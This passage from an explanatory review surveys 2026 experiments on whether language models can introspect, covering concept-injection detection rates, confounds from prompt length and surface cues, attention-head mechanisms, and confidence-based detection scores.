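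The researchers therefore concentrated on the layers where Qwen answered yes much more often about itself than about the other model. Even there, with one combination of layer and strength, it agreed on 29% of trials that it could feel its hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, which is some reason to think that it was detecting something. But the trials without an injection don't measure how readily Qwen agrees to things once somebody has interfered with it, and its answers about hands and cows suggest that it then agrees fairly readily.

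Lederman and Mahowald also withdrew one of their conclusions. When concepts were injected at early layers, Qwen reported injections in itself more often than in the other model, which they had taken as evidence that it has direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it reported injections about as rarely as it had for the other model. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, it reported injections much more often than with the long prompt, though in many cases still less often than when asked about itself. Because the result depends so much on prompt length, it is weak evidence for any theory of how the model detects its own states.

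### Noticing that something is odd

In these experiments the text is the same with and without an injection, so the text cannot explain the difference in the answers. But the model might be using a general ability to notice oddities in either the text or its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, which had both detected injections, reported some of these prompts as injections too. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the text, they could not reliably distinguish these prompts from injections.

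Singh and colleagues conclude that these experiments do not establish introspection in the strong sense, in which a system monitors its own states through a separate process. Their result is compatible with a weaker kind of self-knowledge, in which a model can correctly report that something unusual has happened to it but is unreliable about the cause. Telling a model that it is obsessed with a concept presumably also activates that concept inside it, so the two situations may be more alike internally than the test assumes.

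Surface cues explain another result more fully. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences with labels based on the models' own activations, and the models learned to predict the labels of new sentences. The sentences described right and wrong acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. Since the activations reflected this difference, a model could predict the label just by judging the act. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an activation pattern unrelated to right and wrong, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the most common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the input typically did at least as well as the model, so the model's success there was no evidence of privileged access.

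### Separate mechanisms for whether and where

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model produces its yes-or-no answer about whether it detects an injected concept. They found features that promote "No" by default and become less active when researchers inject a concept. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default, and familiar names suppress that refusal. A strong default "No" may help explain why false alarms are so rare.

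According to Singh and colleagues, adding a single general-purpose vector to the model raised its detection reports by about 75%. How often a model reports an injection therefore depends on how readily it says yes as well as on how well it detects the change. Lederman and Mahowald also found that in trials where their models said no, the injection had often raised the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, but later layers suppressed the "yes".

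Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models to locate an injected concept rather than name it. They gave a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word. They scored only the start of the answer, so the model could not use its own text as evidence. When a concept was injected, three small models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. These models also gave more false alarms than Lindsey's. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B reported a position on 87% of trials without an injection.

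Zou and colleagues traced these answers to attention heads, components that bring information forward from earlier in the text. A group of 32 heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it gave. Making the later heads attend to a different word usually changed the answer to that word. When the researchers reset the group of 32 to its normal outputs, the model tended to answer "none", even though the later heads still carried the location. A model can therefore report no change while some of its components carry accurate information about the change.

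Whether a model can name a state may also depend on the kind of state. Zou and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on which representations a model can put into words. A model that can't put a state into words may have to guess, even when it detects the change.

Models can express many of the concepts that researchers inject. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes a test in which researchers began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected an injected thought, then let the model supply the word. The injected word was the most likely completion for 49 of 101 words in one model and 93 of 99 in another. This does not test detection, because the researchers supplied the "yes". A strong injection may also produce the word without the model recognising it.

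### Can confidence reveal a change that the answer doesn't?

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no sign of detection in the answers of eight smaller models that anyone can download. He gave them ordinary benchmark questions, altered part of their internal processing on some runs, and asked whether anything had changed. To score the reports, he used

$$\text{AUROC}=P(g_1>g_0)+\tfrac12 P(g_1=g_0),$$

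where $g_1$ is a model's detection score on an altered run and $g_0$ is its score on an unaltered one. A score of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007.

The models' activations did contain the missing information. A simple classifier could use them to tell altered runs from unaltered ones, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model trained to report such changes got all 200 test trials right, so it was possible to pass the test.

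One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, but it was less confident on altered runs. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.647, so picking the less confident run from a pair of one altered and one unaltered run would identify the altered one about 65% of the time. Lower confidence would go with wrong answers if the model always said no, but with correct answers if it always said yes. The signal appeared in only one model, so it would be unsafe to rely on confidence in general.

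Both sets of models were small, so size alone doesn't explain why Ferrara's did so much worse than those that Zou and colleagues tested. For each model, Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best, and kept only the 300 concepts whose positions the model had identified most accurately in earlier trials. Ferrara's test covered a wider range of alterations. The questions also differed, and finding the odd word out of ten may be easier than saying whether anything has changed.

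### A few successes do not establish a general ability

Selecting the best concepts and settings is a sensible way to study a mechanism, but it produces a selection effect opposite to the one in the confabulation experiments. Opus 4.1's 20% is also the rate for its best layer and strength, with a prompt that explained what an injection was. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

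We also have little reason to assume that a model that can report one kind of internal state can report others. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of training a model to count how often researchers have duplicated its internal state from one word to the next. The model would probably become very good at this, but it need not learn to notice anything else about itself. Lindsey likewise thinks the most mundane explanation of his results is that the model has several narrow mechanisms. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting injected thoughts when he injected them about two-thirds of the way through its layers, but those injections did not affect whether it accepted a word forced into its response as intended. He had to inject the concept nearer the middle to change that.

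Nobody injects concepts into a model during ordinary use, so even perfect answers about them would be almost no evidence of its overall error rate. The experiments would be more relevant to self-explanation if the injected concept changed a decision. Researchers could inject a concept that makes a model choose Tim over Arya, then ask why it chose him without mentioning the injection. A model that can only detect a change might say that something unusual had influenced it. To explain the choice, it would also have to identify the concept, which Qwen and Llama seldom managed even when the researchers had told them there might be one.
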